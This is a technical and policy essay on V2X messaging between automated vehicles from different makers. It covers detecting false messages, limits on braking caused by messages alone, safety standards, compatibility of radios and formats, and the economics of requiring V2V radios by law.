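Reporting a misbehaving sender and revoking its certificate takes time. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) sets out a format for the reports, and ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) does the same for Europe. Under the European standard, reporting does not happen in real time. A car may upload its report later over home Wi-Fi, and it does not wait for a decision. Other cars then have to obtain the new revocation list. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) discusses having cars contact the certificate system once or a few times a day, which would still leave them exposed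 for hours. More frequent updates use a lot of bandwidth, which *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes as impractical for fast-moving vehicles. Revocation therefore protects cars that meet the sender later, but comes too late for a car that must decide immediately whether to brake.

### Checking whether a message is plausible

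ETSI defines misbehaviour as sending false or misleading information, whether on purpose or by accident. It sorts the checks a receiver can make into five classes, by what the receiver compares the message with. The examples below are for a warning about a stationary vehicle.

| Compared with | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Plausible values | The warning has already expired |
| The sender's earlier messages of the same type | The time of the event changes when the sender repeats the warning |
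| Maps and other local knowledge | The reported position is not on a road |
| The receiver's own sensors | The camera shows an empty lane |
| Other types of message, or other senders | The sender's CAMs give a speed above zero, or a position more than 100 metres from the event |

Most of these checks detect contradictions. If the false values all agree with one another and with the map, only the receiver's sensors or other vehicles can expose them. The sensors don't reach past a blind bend, where the warning would be most useful. Reports from other vehicles can still help there, because a report of a blocked lane is probably false if equipped cars are driving straight through it. But if a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and one in ten is equipped, an equipped car passes only once a minute on average.

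Learned detectors look for subtler patterns. In *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno trained a neural network on simulated traffic to classify groups of five consecutive messages from one sender. The network labelled 95.22 per cent of the groups correctly. It accepted as genuine only 0.9 per cent of the groups from cars that falsely reported having stopped. It also wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of genuine groups, nearly half of them as faked stops.

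At ten messages a second, the detector judges each neighbour every half second. If its error rate stayed at 1.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag each honest neighbour about once every 45 seconds. If one sender in a thousand misbehaved and the detector caught 99 per cent of the false groups of messages, then out of 100,000 groups it would flag 99 false ones and about 1,099 genuine ones, so 92 per cent of its alarms would be mistaken.

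Accuracy also falls when data are missing. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed 20 per cent of the values at random. Their detector was then 82 per cent accurate for cars that kept reporting the same false position and 92 per cent accurate for cars that reported random positions. The detector was also highly vulnerable to attackers who exploited the gaps.

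Both studies used versions of VeReMi, a collection of simulated messages. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a version with more realistic traffic, sensor errors, and new kinds of false message such as feigned braking. It reports that these attacks are harder to detect than those in the earlier extended version that Franceschini and colleagues used, so the 95 per cent figure is probably optimistic.

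Baumgart, in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection*, objects more basically that the share of messages a detector classifies correctly does not show its effect on the road, because one missed false message may cause a crash while a hundred others may make no difference. Franceschini and colleagues partly meet this objection by connecting their detector to simulated platoons. When the detector raises an alarm, the platoon breaks up and each vehicle returns to its own driver or automated system. This prevented practically all the crashes that the false messages would have caused.

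Breaking up a platoon is a sensible response to a doubtful message, but discarding the message may not be, because a strict filter may discard a real emergency alert (Medam, 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*). Medam proposes giving the car 10 milliseconds to classify a message and sending doubtful cases to a roadside computer, which has another 50 milliseconds. The proposal has no test results and needs a roadside computer nearby. A car that can drive safely without messages can more simply treat a doubtful alert as a reason for mild caution.

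### Honest messages that turn out to be wrong

Many false messages will come from honest senders. Satellite signals reflected off buildings can cause a 3-metre error in a car's reported position. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that deliberately reports its position 3 metres to one side, so that it seems to be in the path of oncoming traffic. The receiver may be unable to tell the two apart. A constant offset also passes most consistency checks, because the reported car still moves smoothly at a normal speed.

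A message can also go out of date. Expiry times remove most stale codes, but frozen software can keep sending an old code in new messages that have not expired.

Plans are different, because a plan may be accurate when the car sends it and wrong a second later. A car that has agreed to make room may have to swerve round a child or may get a flat tyre. Even if it cancels at once, the other car may already have begun to move.

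Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022), in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, examined how false messages could disrupt such manoeuvres, identifying 16 kinds of attack and rating eight as high-risk. As one defence, they suggest comparing the announced manoeuvre with the movement the sender reports afterwards. For example, if a car announces that it will brake at 2 metres per second squared, its speed should be 1 metre per second lower after half a second. This half-second check tests whether the sender has started braking as announced, although it may still stop braking later. Standards had no detectors for manoeuvre messages in 2022, and ETSI's 2026 edition still gives examples only for CAMs and DENMs.

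### Ignore, slow down or go ahead

A maker can choose among three rules for how a car uses messages. The car can ignore them, use them to drive more cautiously by slowing down or waiting longer, or use them as grounds for a manoeuvre that it would not otherwise make.

| Rule | False "stopped ahead" | False "yielding to you" | What a true message adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No effect | No effect | Nothing |
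| Add caution | The car slows down for nothing | No effect, because the code gives no reason to slow down | Earlier braking for hidden hazards |
| Permit | The car may cross into the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle that then drives off | The car may pull out in front of a vehicle that does not slow down | Earlier braking, shorter waits and smoother merging |

Suppose car A is waiting to cross a junction while car B approaches at 10 metres per second from 25 metres away. A must travel 12 metres to get clear, which takes 3.5 seconds accelerating from rest at 2 metres per second squared. B will arrive in 2.5 seconds. If A ignores messages or uses them only for caution, it waits. If A treats a false "yielding to you" message as permission to go, it will be about 6 metres into the junction when B arrives, and only hard braking by B can prevent a crash.

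*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulates a worst case for the permitting rule. Received messages controlled the speed of 150 vehicles in city traffic, and 374 of the 1,870 vehicles in the simulation could send false data. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind accelerated almost from a standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. False reports about speed and motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, and 17 of the 105 involved a vehicle that was acting on false data when it collided.

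Honest cars also passed on the effects of false reports. One false report made a stationary car start moving. That car accurately reported its movement, and its report made another car set off. The second car would have reacted even if it had trusted only honest senders.

Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's check that a car keeps a safe speed behind the vehicle ahead. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when messages override a car's own safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often cars with working safeguards would crash. It also used a single traffic scenario with fixed random settings.

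A much safer rule is to let a message decide who goes first only when the car can still stop if the other car fails to yield. For example, two robotaxis that meet in a narrow street may be moving at 1 metre per second, a speed from which each can stop in about 0.4 metres. A false "yielding to you" would leave them stopped face to face and delay them by a few seconds. This rule is enough to resolve many deadlocks, but it does not allow a car to enter a junction in front of fast traffic.

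### The price of unnecessary braking

Under the cautious rule, the risk of a rear-end crash depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a robotaxi travels at 20 metres per second and a human driver follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. The robotaxi receives a false "stopped ahead" message and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. When the driver starts braking, the gap has shrunk to about 13 metres and the driver is going 9 metres per second faster than the robotaxi. The cars collide about three seconds after the robotaxi began to brake.

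If the robotaxi brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the gap is still almost 18 metres when the driver reacts, and the difference in speed is 3 metres per second. The driver can then match the robotaxi's speed by braking moderately, with about 13 metres to spare. A sensible rule would therefore limit the braking that a message alone can cause, and allow harder braking only in response to the car's own sensors.

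The limit makes genuine warnings less useful when they arrive late. Suppose a robotaxi is 60 metres from a stopped car when it receives a warning, and cannot see the car until it is 20 metres away. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes hard on the message alone, it stops in about 39 metres. With the limit, it brakes gently until it sees the car, then brakes hard, and hits the car at about 8 metres per second. Without the message, it would have hit the car at about 15 metres per second. The limit keeps the full benefit of early warnings, as in the blind-junction example, and makes false warnings much less dangerous.

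### What the safety standards require

Four standards deal with different ways an outside message could make a car unsafe, but none sets a minimum accuracy for messages between vehicles.

**ISO 26262** covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A maker rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine how rigorous the development must be. If a faulty message could cause hard braking, the maker has to deal with messages that arrive late, corrupted, repeated or not at all. The maker cannot control how a competitor developed its transmitter, so it has to rely on its own car's checks and braking limit for protection.

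**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a 3-metre position error caused by reflected satellite signals. The maker has to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, test how the car responds and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from design until the end of support. The maker identifies threats, rates their feasibility and the harm they could do, and decides how to treat each risk. The maker of a car that brakes by itself in response to a message cannot simply adopt the risk assessment behind the American certificate system. Brecht and colleagues report that this assessment found no direct danger to life from false messages, but it assumed that messages would only warn a driver.

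**UL 4600**, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole system, including its dependence on outside data. The maker must also monitor the vehicles in service to check whether the safety case's assumptions remain true. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes two remedies when an assumption fails: narrow the system's operating conditions or change the system. For V2V, narrowing could mean ignoring a code on roads where reported positions are often wrong.

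### A safety case for "unable to move"

The code "unable to move" from the eight-code example could illustrate such an argument. Suppose a driverless car uses the code only to slow down before a place it cannot see into, and never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared because of the code alone. The main claim is that using the code this way adds no unreasonable risk. Five narrower claims support it.

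| Claim | Evidence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The car is safe enough without the code | Tests on blind bends with the radio switched off | Drive by sensors alone |
| A false code causes only gentle braking | Analysis of the braking limit; track tests with a car close behind | Resume normal speed once the sensors show a clear road |
| The car rejects most wrong codes | Error rates measured on real traffic, including position errors and stuck values | Discard codes that are unsigned, expired or contradicted by the sender's speed |
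| Nothing but the code, position and time reaches the driving software | Tests of all eight codes and of malformed packets | Shut off the radio |
| These claims stay true in service | A count of codes that the car's sensors later contradict | Stop using the code across the fleet if the count passes a set limit |

The maker also has to decide how much driving is enough. If unnecessary slowing occurs at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without any is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rm* is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that unnecessary slowing happens less than once in 10,000 miles, the maker therefore needs about 30,000 miles without any. To show directly that false codes cause less than one rear-end crash in 100 million miles, it would need 300 million miles without such a crash, more than the 200 million that Waymo's cars have driven.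 The maker therefore has to base its argument mainly on the braking limit and on how often false codes occur, and use crash counts as a later check.

If the maker also wanted to use the code as permission to pass, it would need a different safety case. It would have to show either that the stopped car will stay stopped or that the passing car can always drop back in time if the stopped car moves. Both depend on the other maker's vehicle and on oncoming traffic, so the evidence would be much harder to collect.

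### Whether a receiver lets an infection in

In the 2015 essay for Robohub, Templeton warned that receiving messages could be dangerous even if the car did not act on them. Many security breaches begin with a program that accepts data from strangers, because a flaw in the program can let an attacker take control of the computer. If a V2V receiver had such a flaw, one infected car could infect others with the same software as they drove past. Templeton's simplest defence was for the car to "go deaf", transmitting messages but not receiving them.

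Supporters of a short list can reply that a fixed format leaves little room for such flaws. A test team can try all eight values of a three-bit code, but not the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible values of a 225-byte negotiation message, the largest in Häfner and colleagues' simulations. A message written in ordinary language is harder still to check, because a language model might treat part of it as an instruction. Templeton also thought that if cars do exchange messages, they should keep them simple and examine them closely.

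The reply is sound for the code but not for the whole packet. Before a receiver reads the three-bit code, it has to process a few hundred bytes of addressing, signature and certificate from an unknown sender. Templeton noted that the networks inside cars also use simple messages in a constant format, and researchers still found ways to attack cars through them. One laboratory attack got in through the radio link from the tyre-pressure sensors.

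A better defence combines the short format with a small, separate computer that handles the radio and the certificates. Its only link to the driving software carries a code, a position and a time. An attacker who took over this computer could invent codes but not steer the car. Under the cautious rule, invented codes could cause only gentle braking, though possibly in many cars at once.

Templeton also asked what other cars should do if someone discovered a flaw in one maker's system. If they ignored every message from that maker, cars that use messages only for caution would temporarily lose some true warnings. Cars that rely on messages for permission to make certain manoeuvres would also have to stop making those manoeuvres until the maker had updated its fleet.

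### Anonymity and accountability

The measures that stop strangers from following a car also make it harder to find out who sent a false message. The American design is meant to allow both privacy and tracing by dividing knowledge among organisations. The registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates but cannot read them, while the issuer creates the certificates without knowing which car receives them. At least two organisations would have to collude to get information useful for tracking a car. The misbehaviour authority needs the cooperation of the others to block a misbehaving car, and Brecht and colleagues recommend limiting its requests and regularly auditing the request records.

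Under ETSI's rules, a misbehaviour report includes the original signed message, so the sender cannot plausibly deny having sent it, but the report must not let the misbehaviour authority connect a car's temporary identity with its permanent one. *CATS* (2025) mentions systems that instead give each vehicle a traceable identifier, so authorities can review its past messages by hand. This makes crashes easier to investigate, but anyone who gains access to the records can also reconstruct innocent people's journeys.

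Anonymity also weakens plausibility checks. Each car holds 20 certificates valid at the same time, so one that sends false messages could pose as up to 20 vehicles. Three matching reports of a stopped car may therefore come from a single sender. With fewer certificates, a car could pose as fewer vehicles, but it would have to reuse them sooner, which would make it easier to follow.

The balance is different for robotaxis. At one change every five minutes, 20 certificates last for 100 minutes of driving. Many private cars would need little more than that in a week, but a robotaxi that drives 15 hours a day would use the whole set nine times a day. Most robotaxis carry their company's name on the outside, so a certificate that identified the operator would reduce the company's privacy only slightly, and it would show at once who was responsible for a false code. Passengers still need protection,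 because a record of where a particular robotaxi stopped could reveal who had visited whom. To protect them, the certificate could name the company while the individual car's number kept changing.

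## What vehicles from different makers need in order to understand each other

Suppose one company's robotaxi has stopped and sends "unable to move" as a competitor's car comes up behind. The message helps only if five conditions all hold:

1. The two cars have compatible radios.
2. Each trusts the authority behind the other's certificates.
3. They use the same message format.
4. They give the message the same meaning.
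5. They respond to it in compatible ways.

Failures near the end of the list are harder to notice. A car that misinterprets a code has no sign that anything is wrong, unlike a car with the wrong radio, which receives nothing.

### A common radio

A car with a DSRC radio and a car with a C-V2X radio cannot receive each other's messages, even though both may transmit in the 5.9-gigahertz band. DSRC derives from Wi-Fi and C-V2X from mobile telephony, and they use different methods to share a channel among vehicles.

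A DSRC radio checks that the channel is free before it transmits. If the channel is busy, the radio waits for the other transmission to end and then for a short random time, so that two waiting cars seldom transmit at the same time. A transmission can start at any moment when the channel is free, and it uses the channel's full width, normally 10 megahertz, for about half a millisecond.

The first version of C-V2X, based on the LTE mobile standard, divides time into one-millisecond slots, which all cars keep synchronised. It also divides the channel's bandwidth into subchannels, so several cars can transmit in the same slot. Each car monitors which slots and subchannels are free, picks some and reserves them at regular intervals. *Co-channel Coexistence* (2020) notes that LTE can spread a message over a longer time than DSRC, which makes the message more robust but lowers the data rate.

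Reservations suit regular broadcasts, but two cars may reserve the same slot by chance. An LTE radio that transmits ten times a second typically keeps a reservation for 5 to 15 messages, so the two cars could miss each other's messages for half a second or more. That is long enough for the "emergency stop" code in the eight-code example to expire.

Before a radio can decode a transmission, it has to find where the transmission starts. A DSRC radio looks for a preamble, a fixed pattern at the start of every DSRC transmission. LTE-based C-V2X transmissions have no preamble, and their receivers instead rely on shared slot timing. The two systems also spread the bits of a message across the channel differently. A DSRC radio may detect the energy of a C-V2X signal and wait to transmit, but it cannot recover the message. *Performance Analysis of IEEE 802.11p Preamble Insertion in C-V2X Sidelink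 Signals* (2022) examines adding a DSRC preamble to C-V2X signals, which could help the two systems share a channel but would not let them read each other's messages.

Two C-V2X cars can also have incompatible radios if one has only the LTE version and the other only the 5G version, according to *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026). The LTE version dates from 2017 and the 5G version from 2020. The 5G version handles irregular messages better and can address a message to one car or a group as well as broadcast it. Engineers designed it to supplement the LTE version, and *IEEE 802.11bd & 5G NR V2X* (2019) expected newer vehicles to carry both. *A Vision of C-V2X* (2020) suggests choosing between the two according to what each application needs. By contrast, radios that use the successor to DSRC's original radio standard can communicate with those that use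 the older version.

Governments' spectrum decisions largely determine which radio a car carries. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Europeans have bought more than 2 million vehicles with the Wi-Fi-based radio. China and the United States are choosing C-V2X alone, but it is uncertain whether they will adopt the LTE or the 5G version. Sun and colleagues report that most commercial equipment still uses LTE chips.

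### Certificates that both cars accept

Now suppose both cars have LTE radios, but their certificates come from different authorities, and neither car has the other's authority on its trusted list. The second car decodes "unable to move" correctly but discards the message because it cannot verify that the robotaxi sent it.

Vehicles need a shared list of trusted certificate authorities as well as a common certificate format. *A Study on 5.9 GHz Band V2X Communication Protocol* (2023), a survey by Oki Electric and NEC for the Japanese government, reports that the American, European and Chinese security standards all draw on IEEE 1609.2. A car may therefore be able to read a foreign certificate but have no reason to accept it. Someone has to decide which authorities qualify, publish the list and keep every car's copy up to date.

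In October 2024, the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) tested equipment from several states and suppliers on a track near Cheyenne, Wyoming. USDOT's *DOT Wyoming Traveler Information Message (TIM) Interoperability Test* reports that devices with certificates from two providers, ISS and Autocrypt, worked together. This showed that the certificates were technically compatible, but the test did not use a production trust list, so it did not show that the providers' customers would trust each other on the road.

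Certificates also limit which kinds of message a car may send. In the *4th ETSI C-V2X Plugtests*, a trial of equipment from many suppliers, ETSI (2024) checked that a station does not send a Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) if its certificate does not permit it. If designers put status codes in a new type of message, the authorities would also have to issue new permissions.

### Four regional message sets

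Two cars with compatible radios and mutual trust still can't communicate if one sends an American Basic Safety Message (BSM) and the other can read only European CAMs. The table compares messages for four purposes. The Japanese entries come from plans in Oki Electric and NEC's study, which noted that Japan had not yet chosen its protocols for the 5.9-gigahertz band.

| Purpose | United States | Europe | China | Japan |
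|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine status | BSM, every 100 to 600 milliseconds | CAM, every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds | China's own basic safety message | Broadcast every 100 milliseconds |
| Hard braking ahead | BSM | DENM | Flag in the basic safety message | Broadcast every 100 milliseconds |
| Objects that others detect | Sensor data sharing message | Collective perception message | Sensor sharing message | Position information message from the roadside |
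| Negotiated merge | Manoeuvre sharing and coordinating message | Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM) | Vehicle intention and request message | Agreement request and response messages |

Oki Electric and NEC found no great differences in what the Japanese, American and European messages are for or how vehicles exchange them. The messages differ mainly in detail. The American BSM gives speed in steps of 0.02 metres per second, and the European CAM in steps of 0.01. An American car at 20 metres per second therefore sends 1,000, which would mean 10 metres per second in a CAM. A translator could correct the units but could not supply missing information. For example, it could turn the BSM's disabled-vehicle flag into the DENM cause "stationary vehicle" but would have no basis for choosing a sub-cause.

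Regions also divide information between messages differently. China's Roadside Information message covers hazard warnings, traffic control and driving instructions. Sun and colleagues explain that it combines elements that Europe splits between the DENM and a separate message for traffic signs, so a translator would sometimes have to turn one Chinese message into two European ones.

These regional differences matter little for two robotaxis in Austin, because makers can install American software in all their American cars. A more likely problem is that two cars use different versions of the same regional format. The BSM and the European messages use a compact encoding that leaves out field names and gives each value only as many bits as it needs, so a receiver must know the exact layout.

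Suppose an older car sends one of eight codes in three bits, while a newer car reads four bits as one of sixteen codes. The older car sends 101, "waiting for help", and the next field begins with a 1. The newer car reads 1011, an unrelated code, and then reads every later field one bit out of place. Designers can avoid this with an extension marker, a bit that shows whether newer content is present, but they have to include it from the start.

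### When "yielding" means two things

Suppose two driverless cars, one made by company A and the other by company B, approach a narrow stretch of street from opposite ends. They use the same kind of radio, trust list and message format, and both can send the code "yielding". Company A's cars send it when they plan to slow down for another car, while company B's cars send it only once they have stopped. Each car is travelling at 10 metres per second and would brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it would need 5 seconds and 25 metres to stop.

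If A's car yields, it sends the code at once. B's car takes this to mean that A's car has stopped, and may enter the narrow stretch up to five seconds too soon. If B's car yields instead, it sends no code for five seconds. A's car takes the silence to mean that B's car will keep going, so A's car slows down too, and both cars stop.

The standard could define a code such as "yielding" by something a tester can measure. The code could begin when a car has slowed by 1 metre per second to let another road user go first and plans to stop short of the shared stretch. It would end when that road user has passed or the car starts to speed up. The standard would also specify that the code does not mean the car has stopped, so the receiver must check its speed.

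A track test could then proceed in three steps:

1. The car approaches the narrow stretch at 10 metres per second while another vehicle comes the other way. At the braking rate above, it has slowed by 1 metre per second after half a second, and it must send the code within 0.2 seconds of that moment. A's cars would fail because they send it half a second early, and B's because they send it 4.5 seconds late.
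2. The car slows down in the same place for a lower speed limit, with no other vehicle present. It fails if it sends "yielding".
3. The car receives "yielding" from a vehicle that is still moving at 9 metres per second. It fails if it enters the narrow stretch as though the other vehicle had stopped.

The test with the speed limit checks whether the car slowed for the right reason, which testers cannot tell from its speed alone. But the test covers only the situations they choose.

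The Wyoming test found similar disagreements in a message that already has a standard, the Traveler Information Message, which lets roadside units send warnings about weather, speed limits and roadworks. The message can give the direction of affected traffic through the order of points along a path and through a set of compass directions. Some devices let the path override the compass directions, so two cars could apply the same warning to different traffic.

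Some devices also misinterpreted a counter that shows which version of a warning is newer. The counter runs from 0 to 127 and then returns to 0, but these devices treated 127 as newer than 0 and kept the old warning. They should have subtracted the old number from the new one, added 128 if the result was negative, and accepted the update if the final result was small. Here 0 − 127 + 128 = 1, so version 0 comes right after version 127.

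*V2X Interoperability Test Plan* (Anderson, English and colleagues, 2024) describes how the testers checked this. They sent a weather warning numbered 127, drove the cars round the track, changed the number to 0 and drove round again. Each device had to display the right warning both times. Because the test specifies the correct warning for each number, it can reveal that devices interpret a number differently even when they all decode the message correctly.

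### Compatible responses

Two cars can interpret a code the same way and still respond in ways that conflict. Suppose an ambulance broadcasts the number of the lane it needs. One maker's car is in that lane and tries to move right, as in the i-GAME demonstration. Another maker's car, beside it in the right-hand lane, responds by stopping, which leaves the first car no space to move into.

A standard only has to specify the choices that vehicles must coordinate, such as which way to move for an ambulance. Each maker can still decide how hard its cars brake and what route they take afterwards.

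### Profiles, conformance tests and trials

Standards often leave choices open. A profile narrows them by specifying which optional fields a sender must include, how often it must send them and how accurate they must be. SAE has one profile for sending the BSM over DSRC (J2945/1) and another for sending it over LTE-based C-V2X (J3161/1). Both set minimum requirements in areas such as positioning, radio performance and security. For junctions, Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2026) describes work on checking roadside broadcasts against the CTI 4501 profile so that carmakers can rely on them.

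A conformance test compares one device with the standard. OmniAir, an industry association that certifies V2X equipment, has separate tests for the radio, security, networking and minimum performance. *C-V2X Interoperability Analyzer Software Tool Description and Use* (Song, Pesavento and colleagues, 2025) describes software from NIST, the American standards institute, that automatically checks commercial units against the security, networking and message standards. These tests can find a bad signature or a missing field, but they do not show whether two driverless cars will respond compatibly.

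Two devices can also conform to the same standard and still fail to work together. USDOT gives the example of optional fields, which one deployment may require and another may leave out. Multi-vendor trials test devices against each other to find such conflicts. The Wyoming plan had six roadside set-ups and seven vehicle set-ups, or 42 possible pairings for each scenario. Ten carmakers would need to test 90 pairings to check that each could understand every other, counting each direction separately, because A may understand B even if B misunderstands A.

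ETSI's trial took place in Málaga, Spain, in September 2024 and involved 24 companies. All the vehicle radios used C-V2X.

| Test group | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective perception | 87 | 10 |
| Certificates and security | 58 | 1 |
| Outdoor range and detection | 9 | 0 |
| Conformance of CAMs, DENMs and security | 6 | 0 |
| Messages from pedestrians and cyclists | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 164 | 11 |

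The overall pass rate was 93.7 per cent. One basic test of collective perception messages failed in 7 of its 33 runs, and the participants confirmed that some systems encoded these messages incompatibly. In another test, the instructions called for a sensor angle of −30 degrees, although ETSI's own dictionary allows no value below zero.

The trial also revealed a conflict between two standards, which meant a supplier could follow one correctly and break the other. A car varies the rate and size of its CAMs according to what it is doing, but the rules for the LTE radio required a fixed rate and size.

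The high pass rate partly reflects what the companies chose to test. They had results for only four of the nine planned collective perception tests and one of the eighteen for pedestrians and cyclists. Some tests also had very few runs. The CAM conformance test passed both of its runs, but a device that failed 70 per cent of the time would still pass two runs 9 per cent of the time. ETSI certified no products, and most of the tests examined how devices exchange messages, not how a car drives in response.

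### A short list as a common layer

The interoperability argument for fixed codes is that makers have to agree on less than they would for any richer message. If their vehicles share trajectories, the makers need maps that agree on the lanes, and if their vehicles exchange sentences, they need models that interpret the words the same way. A short list of codes requires only the same few definitions and an agreed place to put the code.

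A short list without optional fields also gives devices that conform to the standard fewer ways to conflict with each other. The problems with optional fields in Wyoming support this, but the counter that went from 127 to 0 shows that even one small number can cause trouble if its rule is unclear.

*Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) summarises a NIST workshop with more than 600 participants, where the need for a standardised or common language was a key theme. But the summary does not favour a short list over other formats, so it is better evidence that a common language is needed than that it should be a short list.

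The main objection to a code list is that it deals with format and meaning but not with radio, trust or behaviour. A C-V2X car cannot receive "unable to move" from a DSRC car, however well the code is defined. Radios are a large part of the practical problem. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports only limited V2X deployments in different markets and none on a massive scale. Agreement on eight codes could therefore look like progress while most cars still had no way to exchange them.

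Supporters can reply that the codes don't need their own radio or certificates. A new optional field in the BSM or CAM could carry them, and cars that already exchange those messages could use the same certificates. This would work for cars with compatible radios if older receivers can skip the new field.

Cars with incompatible radios could exchange codes through company servers instead. In Wyoming, a system that used the mobile network accepted the same encoded messages as the roadside units and handled them as well as an LTE-based one. ITS JPO (2026), a USDOT research office, describes a Michigan system that combines direct radio with network links and works across several suppliers, but it gives no failure rates. Both projects show that a message does not have to depend on one type of radio.

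Companies would still have to authenticate one another's servers and agree to exchange data. Ten companies would need 45 separate links to connect every pair, or ten links to a shared exchange. The exchange would be simpler, but a fault there could disconnect all ten companies at once.

Server links would suit some codes better than others. In the eight-code example, "waiting for help" and "unable to move" expire after three seconds, so a short delay would often be acceptable. "Emergency stop" and "about to set off" expire after half a second, so they would usually need direct radio.

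Neither route makes the cars' responses compatible. The standard could attach a minimum rule to each code that needs one. For example, a car that receives "about to set off" would have to wait if it has not yet begun to pass. Makers would have to test these rules with one another's cars, including what happens when the code arrives just as the receiving car is starting to pass.

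## Whether governments should require vehicles to communicate

The United States, the European Union, China and Japan do not require ordinary new cars to carry a V2V radio. American regulators came closest, proposing a requirement in 2017 but withdrawing it in 2023. Supporters of a mandate argue that without one, too few cars will ever carry the radios for them to be useful. Opponents reply that a technology that offers its first buyers nothing is the wrong one to require, and that a law may lock in a radio that soon goes out of date.

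### The first buyer's problem

A V2V radio is useful to a driver only if the driver encounters other cars that have one. In its 2017 proposal, NHTSA called this a network externality, because each buyer makes everyone else's equipment more useful but gets nothing in return for doing so. People who doubt that others will buy have little reason to buy first. Cars also stay on the road for many years, so makers would have to keep fitting radios through a long period when customers saw no benefit. NHTSA concluded that enough vehicles might never carry the equipment unless the law required it.

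A simple model shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a radio costs *c*, and its owner would gain *B* over the car's life if every other vehicle had one. If only a share *p* of vehicles has one, the owner gains *pB*, so the purchase pays only when

*p* > *c*/*B*

A V2V radio is worth buying only once a certain share of vehicles have one. Templeton's figures from 2013 allow a rough estimate of that share: $100 per radio, 250 million vehicles, and as many as 2,000 lives saved a year if V2V prevented every fatal crash at a blind junction. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million. If every vehicle had a radio, the average car's occupants would gain about $104 a year, or $1,660 over 16 years. The threshold would therefore be 6 per cent of vehicles, or about one year's sales. But few buyers could judge a reduction in risk of eight in a million a year,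 let alone value it as the government does.

Even above the threshold, buyers value the radio at less than it is worth to society, because each collision it prevents spares two cars and the buyer owns only one of them.

The same figures show how much difference a mandate would make. The table assumes that 15 million cars are sold each year and that the number of deaths prevented grows with the square of the share of vehicles equipped.

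| New cars with a radio | Years since the start | Share of all vehicles | Total spent | Deaths prevented so far | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 30% | $7.5 billion | 400 | $19 million |
| All | 10 | 60% | $15 billion | 2,800 | $5.4 million |
| All | 16 | 96% | $24 billion | 10,800 | $2.2 million |
| One in ten | 5 | 3% | $0.75 billion | 4 | $190 million |
| One in ten | 10 | 6% | $1.5 billion | 28 | $54 million |
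| One in ten | 16 | 10% | $2.4 billion | 110 | $22 million |

With a mandate, the cost per death prevented drops below $13 million in the seventh year. If one new car in ten has a radio, the cost is still above that after 16 years. The figure of 2,000 lives is an upper limit, and using NHTSA's lower estimates would raise every cost in the last column to between one and a half times and a little over twice the amount shown. Counting injuries and damage would reduce the costs. The comparison between the two halves of the table depends much less on these figures, because it follows from both cars needing a radio.

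### Templeton's case for starting elsewhere

Templeton accepts much of this. In *V2V vs. the paths to a successful networked technology (Part 1)*, he writes that a cooperative technology which does nothing for its first million buyers can't become widely adopted without a legal mandate. He objects to choosing such a technology in the first place.

He compares V2V with the fax machine. One fax machine is useless, but companies with branch offices bought them in pairs for their own use, and later found that other companies had them too. Fax also ran over existing telephone lines. A driver with a V2V radio can't choose a partner this way, because the radio works only with whichever cars are nearby.

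Templeton would start with traffic signals. A signal that broadcasts when it is about to change helps even the first driver with a receiver, who can slow down early to avoid stopping and save fuel. It could also warn of someone running the red light. Once drivers had radios, messages between cars could follow. A reader suggested the navigation app Waze as another model because it gave useful traffic information even where probably well under 1 per cent of drivers used it. Templeton agreed, and noted that Waze sends everything through a server, so its users don't have to be near each other.

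This is good advice for launching a product, but it might never lead to V2V. Templeton himself says that signal timings can reach cars over the mobile network, because a delay of a second does no harm. Drivers could then have all the early benefits without a short-range radio.

The fax comparison is more encouraging for robotaxis than for private cars. A company with several hundred robotaxis in one city resembles the firm with a branch office, because its cars meet one another constantly and it can equip them all at once. It could use status codes within its own fleet before any competitor adopted them. But fax machines at different firms could connect only because their manufacturers followed a common international standard. If each robotaxi company invents its own codes, the fleets will not be able to exchange messages with one another later.

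Another of Templeton's readers pointed out that a car that uses V2V must also work without it, so nobody may notice when its transmitter fails. A law that requires radios therefore also has to require self-tests or inspections. NHTSA's proposal included a malfunction indicator for this reason.

### The American mandate that never took effect

NHTSA's proposed safety standard, No. 150, would have applied to all new light vehicles. Each would have had to:

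- send and receive Basic Safety Messages in a standard format
- use DSRC, or another radio able to communicate with DSRC
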